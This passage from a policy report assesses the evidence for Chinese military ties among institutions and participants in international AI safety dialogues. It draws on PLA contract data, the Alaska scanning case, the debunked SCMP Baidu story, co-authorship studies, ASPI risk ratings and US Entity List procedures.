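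There is therefore little doubt that Tsinghua as an institution works for the Chinese military. It is harder to say how far this should count against an individual. The Washington Examiner's main complaint was about OpenAI, which employed at least 26 people who had studied or done research at Tsinghua, including at least four who had done AI research there. Treating the university's military work as evidence against everyone associated with it would mean distrusting part of OpenAI's technical staff as well.

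### PLA contract notices

You Zheng's article describes one university at one time. The best source for a wider and more recent view is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It compiles 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The PLA was the buyer in most cases, and state-owned defence companies in some others. Each notice lists the product or service and the winner, and about three-quarters give the price.

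McFaul and colleagues searched procurement documents for a long list of Chinese terms related to AI. They then judged each notice using both a more detailed keyword search of project titles and an OpenAI language model that applied a written definition. When the two methods gave different results, a person decided. The researchers also used the model to extract the winners, bids and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They gathered further information on organisations that had won at least two contracts, and on single-contract winners whose names began with the same four characters as one of those organisations. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent.

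The dataset uses a broad definition of "AI-related" that covers data collection and processing, as well as hardware that might use AI, such as drones and specialised chips. A supplier in the dataset may therefore have sold the PLA something fairly mundane, and the project titles are more informative than the totals.

1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and 338 won two or more. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned enterprises or defence-affiliated research institutions. These appear to be seven state defence companies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and three of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA. Newer suppliers, companies that reported no state ownership, made up 243 of the 338 organisations with two or more contracts. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions.

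The table gives the counts for the institutions most relevant to the dialogues, with some others for comparison.

| Organisation | AI-related contracts, 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences, all institutes | 92 |
| China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence company | 90 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons | 33 |
| iFlytek Digital | 20 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 15 |
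| Tsinghua University | 7 |
| CASIA (included in the academy's 92) | 5 |
| Shenyang Institute of Automation (included in the academy's 92) | 4 |

Tsinghua's contracts include software that generates virtual targets for drones and a prototype system in which several AI agents cooperate to model behaviour. McFaul and colleagues think these projects may help the PLA test drone targeting and improve multi-agent systems. The contracts confirm that Tsinghua's military AI work continued after the 2018 project. Tsinghua won seven contracts, about one in 400 of the total and the same number as Beijing Jiaotong University, so it is not a leading supplier, at least in public procurement.

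CASIA, where Zeng Yi has a research post, has clear military ties. It won contracts to develop algorithms for processing audio and to study how AI could identify magnetic anomalies, which navies use to find submarines. It also holds patents related to groups of drones and to air combat. Forty-four bodies affiliated with the academy bid for work, and CASIA won only about 5 per cent of the academy's 92 contracts.

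The Bitcoin Policy Institute missed this evidence in Sam Lyman's report on the Sanders panel. CASIA's contracts would have supported a more serious point about Zeng's institutional ties than the report's list of newspaper articles does, although they do not show that Zeng worked on any of them.

iFlytek Digital was the only company without declared state ownership to win 20 or more contracts. Its work included a speech-processing and translation system and software to support decisions. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company, until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. Executives of iFlytek were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group, so the two companies probably remain close. None of the nine recurring participants works for either.

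McFaul and colleagues do not mention BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Zhipu in their discussion of suppliers, but this is only weak evidence that the three do no military work. The researchers discuss a small share of the 338 organisations by name and looked into only some of the more than 1,200 that won a single contract. BAAI and Zhipu are on the Entity List, but a listing is a different kind of evidence from a contract.

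### What the notices leave out

McFaul and colleagues used only public documents and say their dataset almost certainly understates the military's AI purchases. It contains no classified contracts and lacks a set of notices from the first four months of 2023. A company that does well in a public tender may also later receive work by invitation or without competition, and outsiders may never see those contracts. The institutions with the most sensitive military work could therefore have unremarkable public totals.

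Zhang Bo's project shows how large the gap might be. Its budget of about $15 million was not far below the $19.8 million in public contracts that the whole Chinese Academy of Sciences won over two years. Among contracts with a published price in the CSET dataset, the average for a research institution was about $161,000. Outsiders know about Zhang's project because a university official boasted about it. Procurement notices may include many small purchases but omit the research programmes that matter most.

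The notices also list organisations rather than individual researchers. Xue Lan and Fu Ying work on policy and diplomacy, so it is hard to see how they could have helped write drone software. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have led AI institutes at Tsinghua, so it would be useful to know which department won each of the university's contracts. If one of their institutes had won one, the tie would be considerably closer than one through the university as a whole.

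CSET's later report *China's Military AI Wish List* recommends that the United States prepare to counter Chinese AI systems that support military decisions while also discussing the responsible use of such systems with China. CSET considers binding commitments unlikely but thinks talks could help establish minimum technical standards. On this view, the PLA's use of AI is part of the reason for dialogue. Participants whose institutions do military work may be well informed about how to prevent accidents, even though joint research with them may be risky.

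### AlphaWar and Zeng Yi

CASIA's military research also includes AlphaWar, a system that plays war games. Chen reported on it in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post about a paper that CASIA scientists published in the Chinese journal *Acta Automatica Sinica* in February 2023. The scientists named the system after AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat human champions at the board game Go. AlphaWar learned from military strategists and by playing against itself.

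The scientists declared that AlphaWar had passed the Turing test, but they meant only that some experienced strategists had played many rounds with or against it without recognising it as a machine. It was still worse than the best human strategists at coordinating units and using weapons. A system can play in a human style without playing especially well, so the result is weaker evidence of military value than it sounds.

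AlphaWar shows that people at CASIA worked on an explicitly military problem with help from military strategists. The paper does not by itself show that the PLA commissioned the system or used it in planning.

There is no known evidence that Zeng Yi took part in AlphaWar. His post at CASIA does not show that he did, because the institute works on a wide range of subjects, including computer vision and robotics, and he is best known for research on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. Unless his name appears in the AlphaWar paper's author list or in a record of the project, AlphaWar is a tie through his institute, and critics should not describe him as one of its developers.

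### The Alaska network case

Stoll, one of the critics of the Sanders panel, cited the targeting of Alaskan networks in 2018 as a reason to distrust Tsinghua. The original account is *Chinese Cyberespionage Originating From Tsinghua University Infrastructure* (2018) by Recorded Future, an American cybersecurity company. The company was studying attacks on Tibetan groups when it found that someone had repeatedly tried to reach a compromised Tibetan server from a single internet address in a large block registered to Tsinghua.

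Between 6 April and 24 June 2018, the same address made more than a million connections to networks in Alaska, including those of the state government and several telecommunications companies. Nearly all of this was scanning, in which a program checks many computers to see which services they offer. Scanning can help an intruder find a weakness, but it does not itself break into a computer. StateScoop's *Alaska networks were probed by Chinese university after governor's trade mission* reported that nobody had detected a breach.

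Recorded Future inferred a motive mainly from the timing. Alaska's governor led a trade mission to China in late May, and a possible gas pipeline was one of the main subjects. The scanning increased for a few days before the delegation arrived, fell while it was there, and rose sharply as it left. The same address also probed organisations in Kenya, Brazil and Mongolia, where China had or was planning large investments. It scanned the German carmaker Daimler a day after the company cut its profit forecast because of US-China trade tensions. Recorded Future concluded with "medium confidence" that state-sponsored Chinese hackers were responsible.

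This is a reasonable inference about who might have wanted the information, but it supports much weaker conclusions about Tsinghua. Recorded Future noted that the address was probably a gateway or proxy, a machine that passes on traffic for other computers and appears to outsiders to be the source of that traffic. The person behind the scanning could have been a state hacker with a university account, a student, an employee, or an intruder who had taken over a computer on campus. Recorded Future could not tell which from the address, though Tsinghua might have been able to from its own records.

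The connection to the Tibetan attack is even less certain. The compromised server contained a backdoor (a hidden way in) that opened for three minutes every hour and accepted only messages in a particular format. Recorded Future saw 23 connection attempts from the Tsinghua address, none in the right format. The company suggested that the hackers either did not know how to operate the backdoor or were probing the Tibetan network for other reasons and had nothing to do with the backdoor. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported at the time that the exact connection between the university's network and the Tibetan espionage was unclear.

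Most of these qualifications disappeared as others repeated the story. In a Reuters report, *Chinese hackers targeted U.S. firms, govt after trade mission*, Bing and Stubbs (2018) wrote that hackers "operating from an elite Chinese university" had used computers at Tsinghua. The Strategist later wrote that cyberattacks around the world had been linked to the university's servers. By 2024, a US congressional committee listed "alleged cyberattacks" as part of what it called Tsinghua's documented history of serving China's security establishment, in a passage that the Washington Examiner quoted. The committee may have had other incidents in mind as well. The later versions omit that the address was probably a gateway and that the activity in Alaska consisted of scanning.

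The address proves that the traffic passed through Tsinghua's network. To show that the university was responsible, an investigator would also need evidence that it had ordered the scanning or knowingly allowed it. The case has no bearing on Xue Lan or the other Tsinghua participants, whose only connection to it is working at the university.

### How Baidu acquired a link to the PLA

The Alaska report was careful at first and became less so as others repeated it, but the Baidu story was wrong from its first retelling. On 12 January 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA laboratory had tested its military AI on two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark. On the next trading day, Baidu's shares fell 11.5 per cent in Hong Kong, reducing its market value by about HK$36 billion.

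Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) checked the newspaper's story against its only source, a Chinese journal article from December 2023. Employees of a PLA university wrote the article, and the journal belonged to a research institute of a state-owned shipbuilder. But the article only proposed a design for an AI agent that would predict how a battle might develop, and described it as a preliminary idea. The newspaper wrote about the agent as though it already existed.

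The researchers also claimed to have experimented with commercial models. According to Pekingnology, these experiments consisted of three prompts and three answers. The researchers first listed the forces on each side in a conflict between the United States and Libya and asked Ernie to plan the American attack. They then asked how Libya should respond. Finally, they gave Spark a map of a war between Iraq and an American-led coalition and asked what several of the units would do next. Pekingnology matched one picture in the article to publicly available images, which is further evidence that a person chose the material.

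The newspaper nevertheless described an automated exchange in which the military AI converted sensor data and reports from the front line into text or images, sent them to the commercial models and generated further prompts without human involvement. Part of the mistake came from a Chinese phrase meaning "fully automatic". The researchers had used it to describe how a future system would work out the course of a battle, but the newspaper applied it to the tests themselves. The newspaper did admit that the researchers had given no details of a link between the two systems, which Pekingnology explains by saying that no link existed.

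The newspaper also dated the simulated attack on Libya to 2011, which suggests that it did not read the prompts closely. The prompt and Ernie's answer mention F-111F bombers and the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea*, which match the American air raid of 1986. The United States had retired both by 2011.

A false tie can arise from fairly ordinary mistakes. Military researchers described a proposed system in confusing language and called a few questions typed into a chatbot "experiments". A journalist mistook the proposal for a working system and the questions for a connection between two systems. Investors then reacted as if Baidu were cooperating with the PLA, which would have put it at risk of US sanctions.

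Pekingnology's rebuttal is convincing about this article, but its conclusion that there was "no link with PLA" needs qualifying. PLA researchers did use Baidu's product to think about a military problem, as Pekingnology accepts in a narrow sense. The article contains no evidence that Baidu helped them or knew about it. Pekingnology examined only one paper, so its rebuttal cannot show that Baidu has no military customers elsewhere.

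The distinction between using a company's product and working with the company has become more important as language models have spread. In a later study, Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA was very likely using models from Tsinghua, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, as well as Meta and OpenAI, for intelligence work. If use by the PLA were enough to establish a military tie, Meta and OpenAI would have one too. A contract, a payment or help in adapting the model would be much better evidence of a tie.

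Even if the Baidu story had been accurate, it would have been weak evidence against Zhang Ya-Qin, a dialogue participant. He was Baidu's president until 2019, more than four years before the journal article appeared and well before the company released Ernie as a public chatbot.

### The documents and their links to participants

The last column of the table gives the closest known connection to someone who has taken part in the dialogues.

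| Institution | Document | Date | Kind of tie | Link to a named participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua | You Zheng's article | June 2018 | Institutional: military AI laboratory and combat project; personal for Zhang Bo | Employer of Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu; no known role in either |
| Tsinghua | ASPI's article in The Strategist | 2019 | Institutional: defence laboratories and students sponsored by the nuclear weapons programme | Same employer; no known role |
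| Tsinghua | Study by McFaul and colleagues | Contracts from 2023–24 | Institutional: seven AI-related contracts | Same employer; departments not identified |
| CASIA | Study by McFaul and colleagues | Contracts from 2023–24 | Institutional: five AI-related contracts | Employer of Zeng; no known role |
| CASIA | AlphaWar paper | February 2023 | Institutional: research on war games | Employer of Zeng; no known role |
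| iFlytek Digital | Study by McFaul and colleagues | Contracts from 2023–24 | Institutional: 20 AI-related contracts | None among the nine recurring participants |
| Tsinghua | Report by Recorded Future | August 2018 | Unproven: scanning through a campus address by an unknown person | None beyond the shared employer |
| Baidu | PLA researchers' journal article | December 2023 | No tie shown: use of a public chatbot | Zhang Ya-Qin was president until 2019 |
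| Zhipu | Study by Recorded Future | June 2025 | No tie shown by use alone: PLA very likely used its models | Its chief executive signed the IDAIS Beijing statement |

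## Joint papers and university risk ratings

Unlike procurement notices, which name the organisations that supply the PLA, research papers name individuals and so could reveal personal ties. Most publication studies count papers by institution and do not examine those ties.

Researchers collect a set of papers, record each author's stated affiliation, and count the papers with at least one affiliation on a list of military or defence-linked institutions. The result depends heavily on that list, and the count gives a paper on medical scans the same weight as one on missiles.

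### European–Chinese papers on AI

An early example is *AI entanglements*, published in November 2023 by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank. Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023) searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications, for a long list of AI terms and kept only papers that OpenAlex also classed as AI. Each paper needed at least one author at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong and one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland, and no more than 20 authors in total. This left 36,951 papers from 2017 to 2022, about 47 per cent with British co-authors.

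On 16,386 of the papers, a Chinese author listed an affiliation with an institution that the PLA controls or has close ties to. That is 44 per cent of the papers, which MERICS describes as "roughly half". The most prominent partners included the Seven Sons of National Defence, Xidian University, and the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's top research university.

The papers vary widely. Examples listed by Arcesati and colleagues include one on missile guidance, by authors at Cranfield University in England and the Beijing Institute of Technology, and one on transferring clothing styles between pictures of people, by authors at Leiden University and the PLA's defence technology university. In *Europe still working with China on military and surveillance uses*, Arcesati told the research-policy news service Science|Business that a significant proportion of the papers concerned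 medical AI. About half of the papers in the full set disclosed a funder, and only seven named China's National Defense Basic Scientific Research Program. Other military funding may have gone undisclosed, but the gap between seven and 16,386 shows how much the count depends on the authors' employers.

MERICS also used a much better test. It searched for papers with terms linked to particular uses, such as target tracking or biometric surveillance, and checked which of them had a partner with a worrying record in the same area. One of the papers it found, from 2022, had an author at the German armed forces' university in Munich and others at the PLA Information Engineering University. The paper was about extracting information from satellite and aerial images, which automated targeting also requires.

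The study has a large gap for assessing participants in the dialogues. MERICS left Tsinghua out of its set of military-linked institutions, even though it says the university does important military AI research and trains PLA students in computer science. A joint paper with Tsinghua therefore counts toward the 16,386 only if an institution in that set also took part. The corpus also excludes purely Chinese collaborations, so a paper by a Tsinghua professor and a PLA laboratory would not appear unless a European also took part.

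CASIA, Zeng Yi's institute, appears among the examples, with papers on recognising emotion in speech and on detecting attempts to fool face-recognition systems. MERICS classes these as public-security risks. Its list gives titles and institutions but not authors, so it doesn't show whether Zeng worked on these papers. Arcesati and colleagues also point out that OpenAlex tends to credit the work of all a university's divisions to the university as a whole, which makes it hard to tell a civilian department from a defence one.

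### American military funding and Chinese co-authors

The US House of Representatives' committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party used a wider definition. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by Republican staff of that committee and the House education committee, sorts defence-linked universities into four categories:

- Military universities directly under the Central Military Commission.
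- The Seven Sons of National Defence, which come under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.
- About 60 universities, including Tsinghua and Peking University, that the government's defence industry agency, SASTIND, helps to supervise.
- Other civilian universities with defence laboratories, designated defence research areas or clearance for classified work.

The staff found more than 8,800 papers that acknowledged funding from the US Department of Defense and had a co-author at a Chinese institution. Another 185 acknowledged funding from American intelligence agencies. More than 2,000 of the Pentagon-funded papers had a Chinese co-author from what the report calls China's defence research and industrial base. That category covers the PLA and weapons manufacturers, but also the universities that SASTIND helps to supervise and companies such as Huawei. The staff would therefore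 count a paper with a single co-author from Tsinghua, whereas MERICS would not have counted it, so the two totals cannot sensibly be compared or added.

"Pentagon-funded" typically means that the Pentagon gave money to researchers for a particular topic, and they then worked with Chinese colleagues on part of the project or on a paper. The report raises the concern that the Chinese authors gained knowledge from the work, which is reasonable given some of the subjects, such as high-performance explosives and drone networks. It does not claim that the money went to them.

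In the committee's account, the universities' replies dealt more with joint institutes in China than with the papers. Georgia Tech decided to close its Shenzhen institute and cut back its partnership with Tianjin University. The University of California, Berkeley, said it had begun to give up its ownership of the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute, whose researchers, according to the committee, had worked with Chinese defence bodies on dual-use and military technology. In October 2024 the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the University of Michigan to review its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and in January 2025 Michigan announced that it would end the partnership, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. The universities seem to have decided that the partnerships were no longer worth the security risk or the political trouble, but these decisions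 are not admissions that any particular paper had helped the PLA.

### The study of Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI

In December 2025 the business intelligence firm Strategy Risks published *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a study of two state-backed Chinese laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). The Human Rights Foundation sponsored the study, and its announcement, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), credits the firm without naming individual authors. The two laboratories published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, almost 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors, according to *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), an article by NTD, an American broadcaster strongly critical of Beijing.

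Strategy Risks reversed MERICS's approach by choosing two laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI, for their ties to the state and then counting their foreign collaborations. Zhejiang Lab has partnerships with six PLA institutes. SAIRI's head since 2020 has been Lu Jun, a senior scientist from China Electronics Technology Group, which is a state defence company under US sanctions. SAIRI also helped develop an AI-assisted system for shooting training.

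The figure of 3,000 is much less informative, because it includes papers on any subject with an overseas author. The firm's account of some papers also relies on how someone might use the results. The Human Rights Foundation describes one program, AlphaTracker, as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". NTD adds that it is a tool for analysing animal behaviour. Someone could adapt animal-tracking software to track people, but the foundation's readers would not know that it needed adapting.

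Neither laboratory appears to have a regular place in the safety dialogues. None of the nine recurring participants holds a main post at either one, and Concordia AI lists neither laboratory among the founders of CnAISDA. Someone from either laboratory may still have attended a meeting without signing its statement. Zhejiang University is a more distant connection, since it helped found Zhejiang Lab and had people at the Singapore exchange.

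SAIRI, founded by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is easy to confuse with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does take part in the dialogues. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, spoke at the IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024 but did not sign the statement. His colleague Lu Chaochao joined a panel in Singapore in April 2025, according to Xinhua Silk Road, a Chinese state news service. Anyone who uses the Strategy Risks study against Zhou has probably confused the two institutions.

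### How ASPI rates universities

ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker, a database of Chinese universities' defence links, gives each institution a risk rating of low, medium, high or very high. The rating estimates how likely a foreign partner's research is to end up helping the Chinese military or security services. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) explains that its analysts use a matrix to record each university's number of defence laboratories and defence research topics, the strength of its partnerships with the arms industry, the agency that supervises it, and any known or alleged espionage. They sometimes add other factors, such as Shanghai University's links to China's territorial claims at sea. ASPI does not say how much weight each factor gets.

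The US State Department helped pay for the original tracker in 2019. In September 2025 ASPI expanded it and revised ratings throughout, because dozens of leading universities had deepened their research partnerships with state-owned arms manufacturers, as The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* reports. ASPI now updates the tracker monthly, most recently in November 2026. It charges for access to nearly all the profiles, and its *Help & Support* page lists only three free ones: Peking University, Shanghai University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The exact current ratings of Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong are therefore behind the paywall, but Baylor University's *China Defense Universities Tracker* page, a guide for its own researchers, lists Tsinghua among the universities that ASPI rates as high or very high risk.

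| Institution | ASPI rating | Reasons in public view | Latest change to profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University | High | Defence laboratories and research areas, arms industry ties, SASTIND supervision, secret-level clearance, nuclear weapons links | November 2026 |
| Tsinghua University | High or very high | ASPI's earlier article cited defence laboratories, students sponsored by the nuclear weapons programme, and alleged cyberattacks | September 2026 |
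| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | For subscribers only | Runs a defence laboratory for micro- and nano-fabrication with Peking University | October 2026 |
| CASIA | None | ASPI does not rate institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | September 2026 (profile added) |

ASPI's *Peking University* profile illustrates the kind of evidence behind a high rating. It reports that an Advanced Technology Institute has overseen the university's defence research since 2006 and supervises four major defence laboratories. The university also runs a research centre with the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons, and the centre's founding director developed China's first neutron bomb. SASTIND has designated three defence specialities at the university, all nuclear.

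Most of this has little to do with AI. The profile lists an AI laboratory, the Key Laboratory of Machine Perception, among those that do dual-use research but may not be dedicated defence laboratories. The university also set up a doctoral programme in information science and mechanics with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences in 2021. But AI is not among ASPI's stated reasons for the high rating, so the rating is a poor guide to the work of an AI researcher there such as Huang Tiejun. Slightly more than 4 per cent of the undergraduates who found jobs after graduating in 2023 went into the defence and military sector, a small share, but a notable one for a civilian university.

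Alleged espionage also affects the ratings, so the scanning of Alaskan networks may have helped raise Tsinghua's rating. If it did, a critic who cites both the rating and the scanning counts the same evidence twice.

A high rating has no legal force, unlike a place on the Entity List, and ASPI calls the tracker "not a tool for profiling individuals". It is meant to help universities and companies decide whether to start a joint project, and it is useful for that. A foreign laboratory about to share unpublished work with Peking University should want to know about its four defence laboratories.

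### From a university to one researcher

A university's record is a poor guide to any one researcher's military ties. Suppose a university has 10,000 AI researchers, 300 of whom have published with PLA institutions. If its AI safety researchers are as likely as their colleagues to have done this, the chance that one picked at random has is 3 per cent, even though the university's military tie is real.

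If an organiser invited ten researchers chosen in the same way, the chance that at least one had a PLA co-author would rise to 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. An organiser who runs enough meetings will eventually invite such a person, and finding one is very weak evidence about the other nine.

The share of papers written with PLA partners can also be much larger than the share of researchers who work with them. Suppose the 10,000 researchers wrote 20,000 papers in all, and each of the 300 wrote ten different papers with PLA partners. Those 3,000 papers would be 15 per cent of the total, although only 3 per cent of the researchers worked on them. For the same reason, MERICS's 44 per cent is not the chance that a Chinese AI researcher works with the military.

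However, most dialogue participants are senior, so they are not a random sample. Professors who run large groups put their names on many papers, including ones their students started, so they have more opportunities to acquire a military co-author. If 500 of the 10,000 researchers lead groups, and 60 of those leaders are among the 300, the chance is 12 per cent for a leader and about 2.5 per cent for everyone else.

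The laboratory can matter even more, because military work tends to cluster. Suppose 240 of the 300 work in 20 laboratories that employ 800 people in total. A researcher in one of those laboratories has a 30 per cent chance of having published with the PLA, compared with less than 1 per cent for the other 9,200 people at the university. The head of one of the 20 laboratories probably signs most of its papers, so his or her chance would be much higher than 30 per cent.

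Between 2011 and 2014, according to the risk-intelligence firm Kharon, military officials stationed observers in a materials laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong that was developing aircraft parts for flight at five times the speed of sound. This is strong evidence that the laboratory's lead scientist had military ties and a reason to ask about anyone else who worked there, but it is almost no evidence about a computer scientist elsewhere at the university. At Tsinghua, Zhu Jun belonged to the team that You Zheng praised for its military research. Arcesati and colleagues list Zhu as director of a machine-learning centre that the university runs with the German company Bosch. A member of that centre is closer to the military work than most people at Tsinghua, but may still have had no part in it.

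The likelihood of having military co-authors also depends on a researcher's subject, and safety researchers may not be typical. Scholars of AI governance such as Xue Lan seldom co-author engineering papers. Specialists in adversarial attacks study something that armed forces want to understand, so they may be more likely than average to have military co-authors.

No known study counts military co-authorship among dialogue participants or across AI safety papers. Such a study would not be hard to do. MERICS's search terms included "AI alignment", so a researcher could pull the relevant papers from the same database. For the nine recurring participants, a researcher could go through the publication lists by hand, check where each co-author worked at the time, and read any paper with a PLA author to see what it was about and who funded it. Searching by name alone would be unreliable because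 many Chinese researchers have the same name in the Latin alphabet.

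## US government lists: what a listing shows and what it restricts

When US officials put an organization on a government list, they publish their conclusion but keep most of the evidence private, so outsiders can't judge that evidence as they can with contract notices and joint papers. The Entity List matters most for the dialogues because it includes BAAI and Zhipu, and Zhipu's chief executive signed the IDAIS Beijing statement. The Pentagon keeps two other lists, with different purposes and effects.

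### How a name gets onto the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, publishes the list, but a committee from several departments decides who is on it. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, which is part of the export regulations, sets out the procedure:

1. A department on the End-User Review Committee proposes a name. The members are Commerce (the chair), State, Defense and Energy, plus the Treasury where appropriate.
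2. The committee votes within 30 days, unless all the members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a name.
3. A department that dislikes the result can take the matter to a more senior committee, then to a review board, and finally to the president.
4. BIS publishes the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The published entry gives the listed organisation's aliases and addresses, the items that need a licence, and how officials will treat licence applications. A short explanation accompanies the entry.

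According to BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the committee can add a body only if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the body has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is far lower than the one for a criminal conviction. The committee can list a body for what it might do, and "foreign policy interests" covers much more than military work.

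BIS does not have to give notice or invite comments before it publishes a listing. A BIS rule (2008) gave listed bodies an explicit right to ask for removal. They write to the committee's chair, and BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare. The same departments then vote. Removal must be unanimous, whereas adding a body takes three of the four votes if the Treasury takes no part. Any one department can therefore block a removal unless the others escalate the dispute. The regulations allow no further appeal against the final decision.

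The committee also reviews the list every year, according to BIS guidance. Removal during this review also requires a unanimous vote, so an organization can stay on the list for years without having done anything new.

### Zhipu and BAAI

In May 2024 Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Zhipu as the only Chinese developer of frontier models to do so, while Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025. Zhipu also endorsed a set of Chinese safety commitments on 24 December 2024. About three weeks later, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List along with nine other companies, six of them with "Zhipu" in their names.

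BIS (2025) justifies all ten listings in one sentence, which says the entities advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It does not identify a military customer, a product or a date, and the same sentence would fit almost any strong Chinese laboratory whose research the PLA might find useful. BIS was more precise about another company in the notice, which it accused of helping to develop lithography technology for advanced chip factories. Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, but the notice does not mention the university.

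Commerce added BAAI to the Entity List on 25 March 2025, under the Trump administration. BIS accused it of acquiring and trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation. BIS also said that BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had "developed large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes". This is more specific than the reason given for listing Zhipu, because it describes what the two organisations had made and for what purpose, but it does not identify the models, the chips or the part of the military involved.

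The accusation is also ambiguous because BIS made it against BAAI and Wisdom Technology together. The notice lists addresses for both on the third floor of the same building, so they are probably connected, but BIS did not explain how. BAAI is best known for its AI models. If Wisdom Technology developed the chips, the part of the accusation about chips may have little to do with BAAI.

BAAI called the listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it. The academy described itself as a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution" that makes its results openly available, according to Wency Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*. Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025) reported that it also cited its part in international dialogues on AI safety. It had released nearly 100 datasets and about 200 models,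 which had more than 600 million downloads. MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025) reported that the academy denied the decision had "any factual basis".

Little of this answers the accusation. A laboratory that publishes most of its models can still build others for the military, and the military can download the public ones anyway. Taking part in safety dialogues does not rule out defence work either. BAAI may be "non-governmental" in its legal form, but it has state backing. However, BIS gave BAAI very little to rebut, and an institution that has done no defence work would struggle to prove it without knowing which project the committee had in mind.

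There is no public sign that either Zhipu or BAAI has come off the list since.

BIS can put individuals as well as organisations on the Entity List (BIS, *Entity List*). Its March 2025 notice did not name BAAI's leaders, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, so the listing is evidence only of an institutional tie.

### Other signatories and institutions

The Chinese safety commitments of December 2024 help show how much a listing distinguishes one company from another. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) names 17 companies as the first signatories, and at least six of them belong to corporate groups with a company on the Entity List.

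| Signatory | Year of listing | Main official reason |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 2019 | Alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran |
| iFlytek | 2019 | Repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang |
| Megvii | 2019 | Same as iFlytek |
| SenseTime | 2019 | Same as iFlytek |
| 360 Security Technology | 2020 | Risk of obtaining goods for the Chinese military |
| Zhipu | 2025 | Support for military modernisation through AI research |

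Fourth Paradigm, another signatory, appears to be a seventh, since Commerce reportedly added it in March 2023. That would make about two in five.

Only two of the six companies in the table were listed mainly for military reasons. BIS (2019) listed iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime alongside police bodies in Xinjiang. Their listings are serious evidence about surveillance and human rights, but not about ties to the PLA. Some of these companies may also have military ties, but showing that would require separate evidence.

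The count would also be lower if it included only exact legal names rather than corporate groups. One company signed as 360 Security Technology, while BIS listed Qihoo 360 Technology Company, a different legal name, in 2020. SenseTime signed through a Shanghai company, while the 2019 notice has only "Sense Time". DeepSeek appears among the signatories as "DeepQuest", apparently a literal translation of its Chinese name, so a search for "DeepSeek" would miss it.

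The status of universities and laboratories matters more for the dialogues. Neither of the 2025 notices that added Zhipu and BAAI names Tsinghua, CASIA or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They could have been listed on another date, and only the current list in the Code of Federal Regulations can settle the question. BIS warns that the copy on its website may lack recent changes. Commerce has listed some institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences individually, including the Institute of Computing Technology, but that institute's listing does not cover CASIA. Anyone who claims that one of these institutions is on the Entity List should be able to cite the notice that added it.

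### The Pentagon's two lists

The Pentagon publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" under section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. The list covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, according to 电子产品世界's *美国更新1260H清单* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade press. The legal definition is broad, including both companies that the Chinese military owns or controls and those that contribute to military-civil fusion, for example by receiving certain kinds of state support.

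The June 2026 update added Alibaba and Baidu and brought the Pentagon's list to 188 companies (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*). The headline of Jamison's *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) wrongly presents all 188 as new. The list also includes Tencent and Huawei. All four companies endorsed the Chinese safety commitments, so at least nine of the 17 signatories, counted by corporate group, are on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list or both. When more than half of an industry's leading companies are listed, working for a listed company is weak evidence about a participant.

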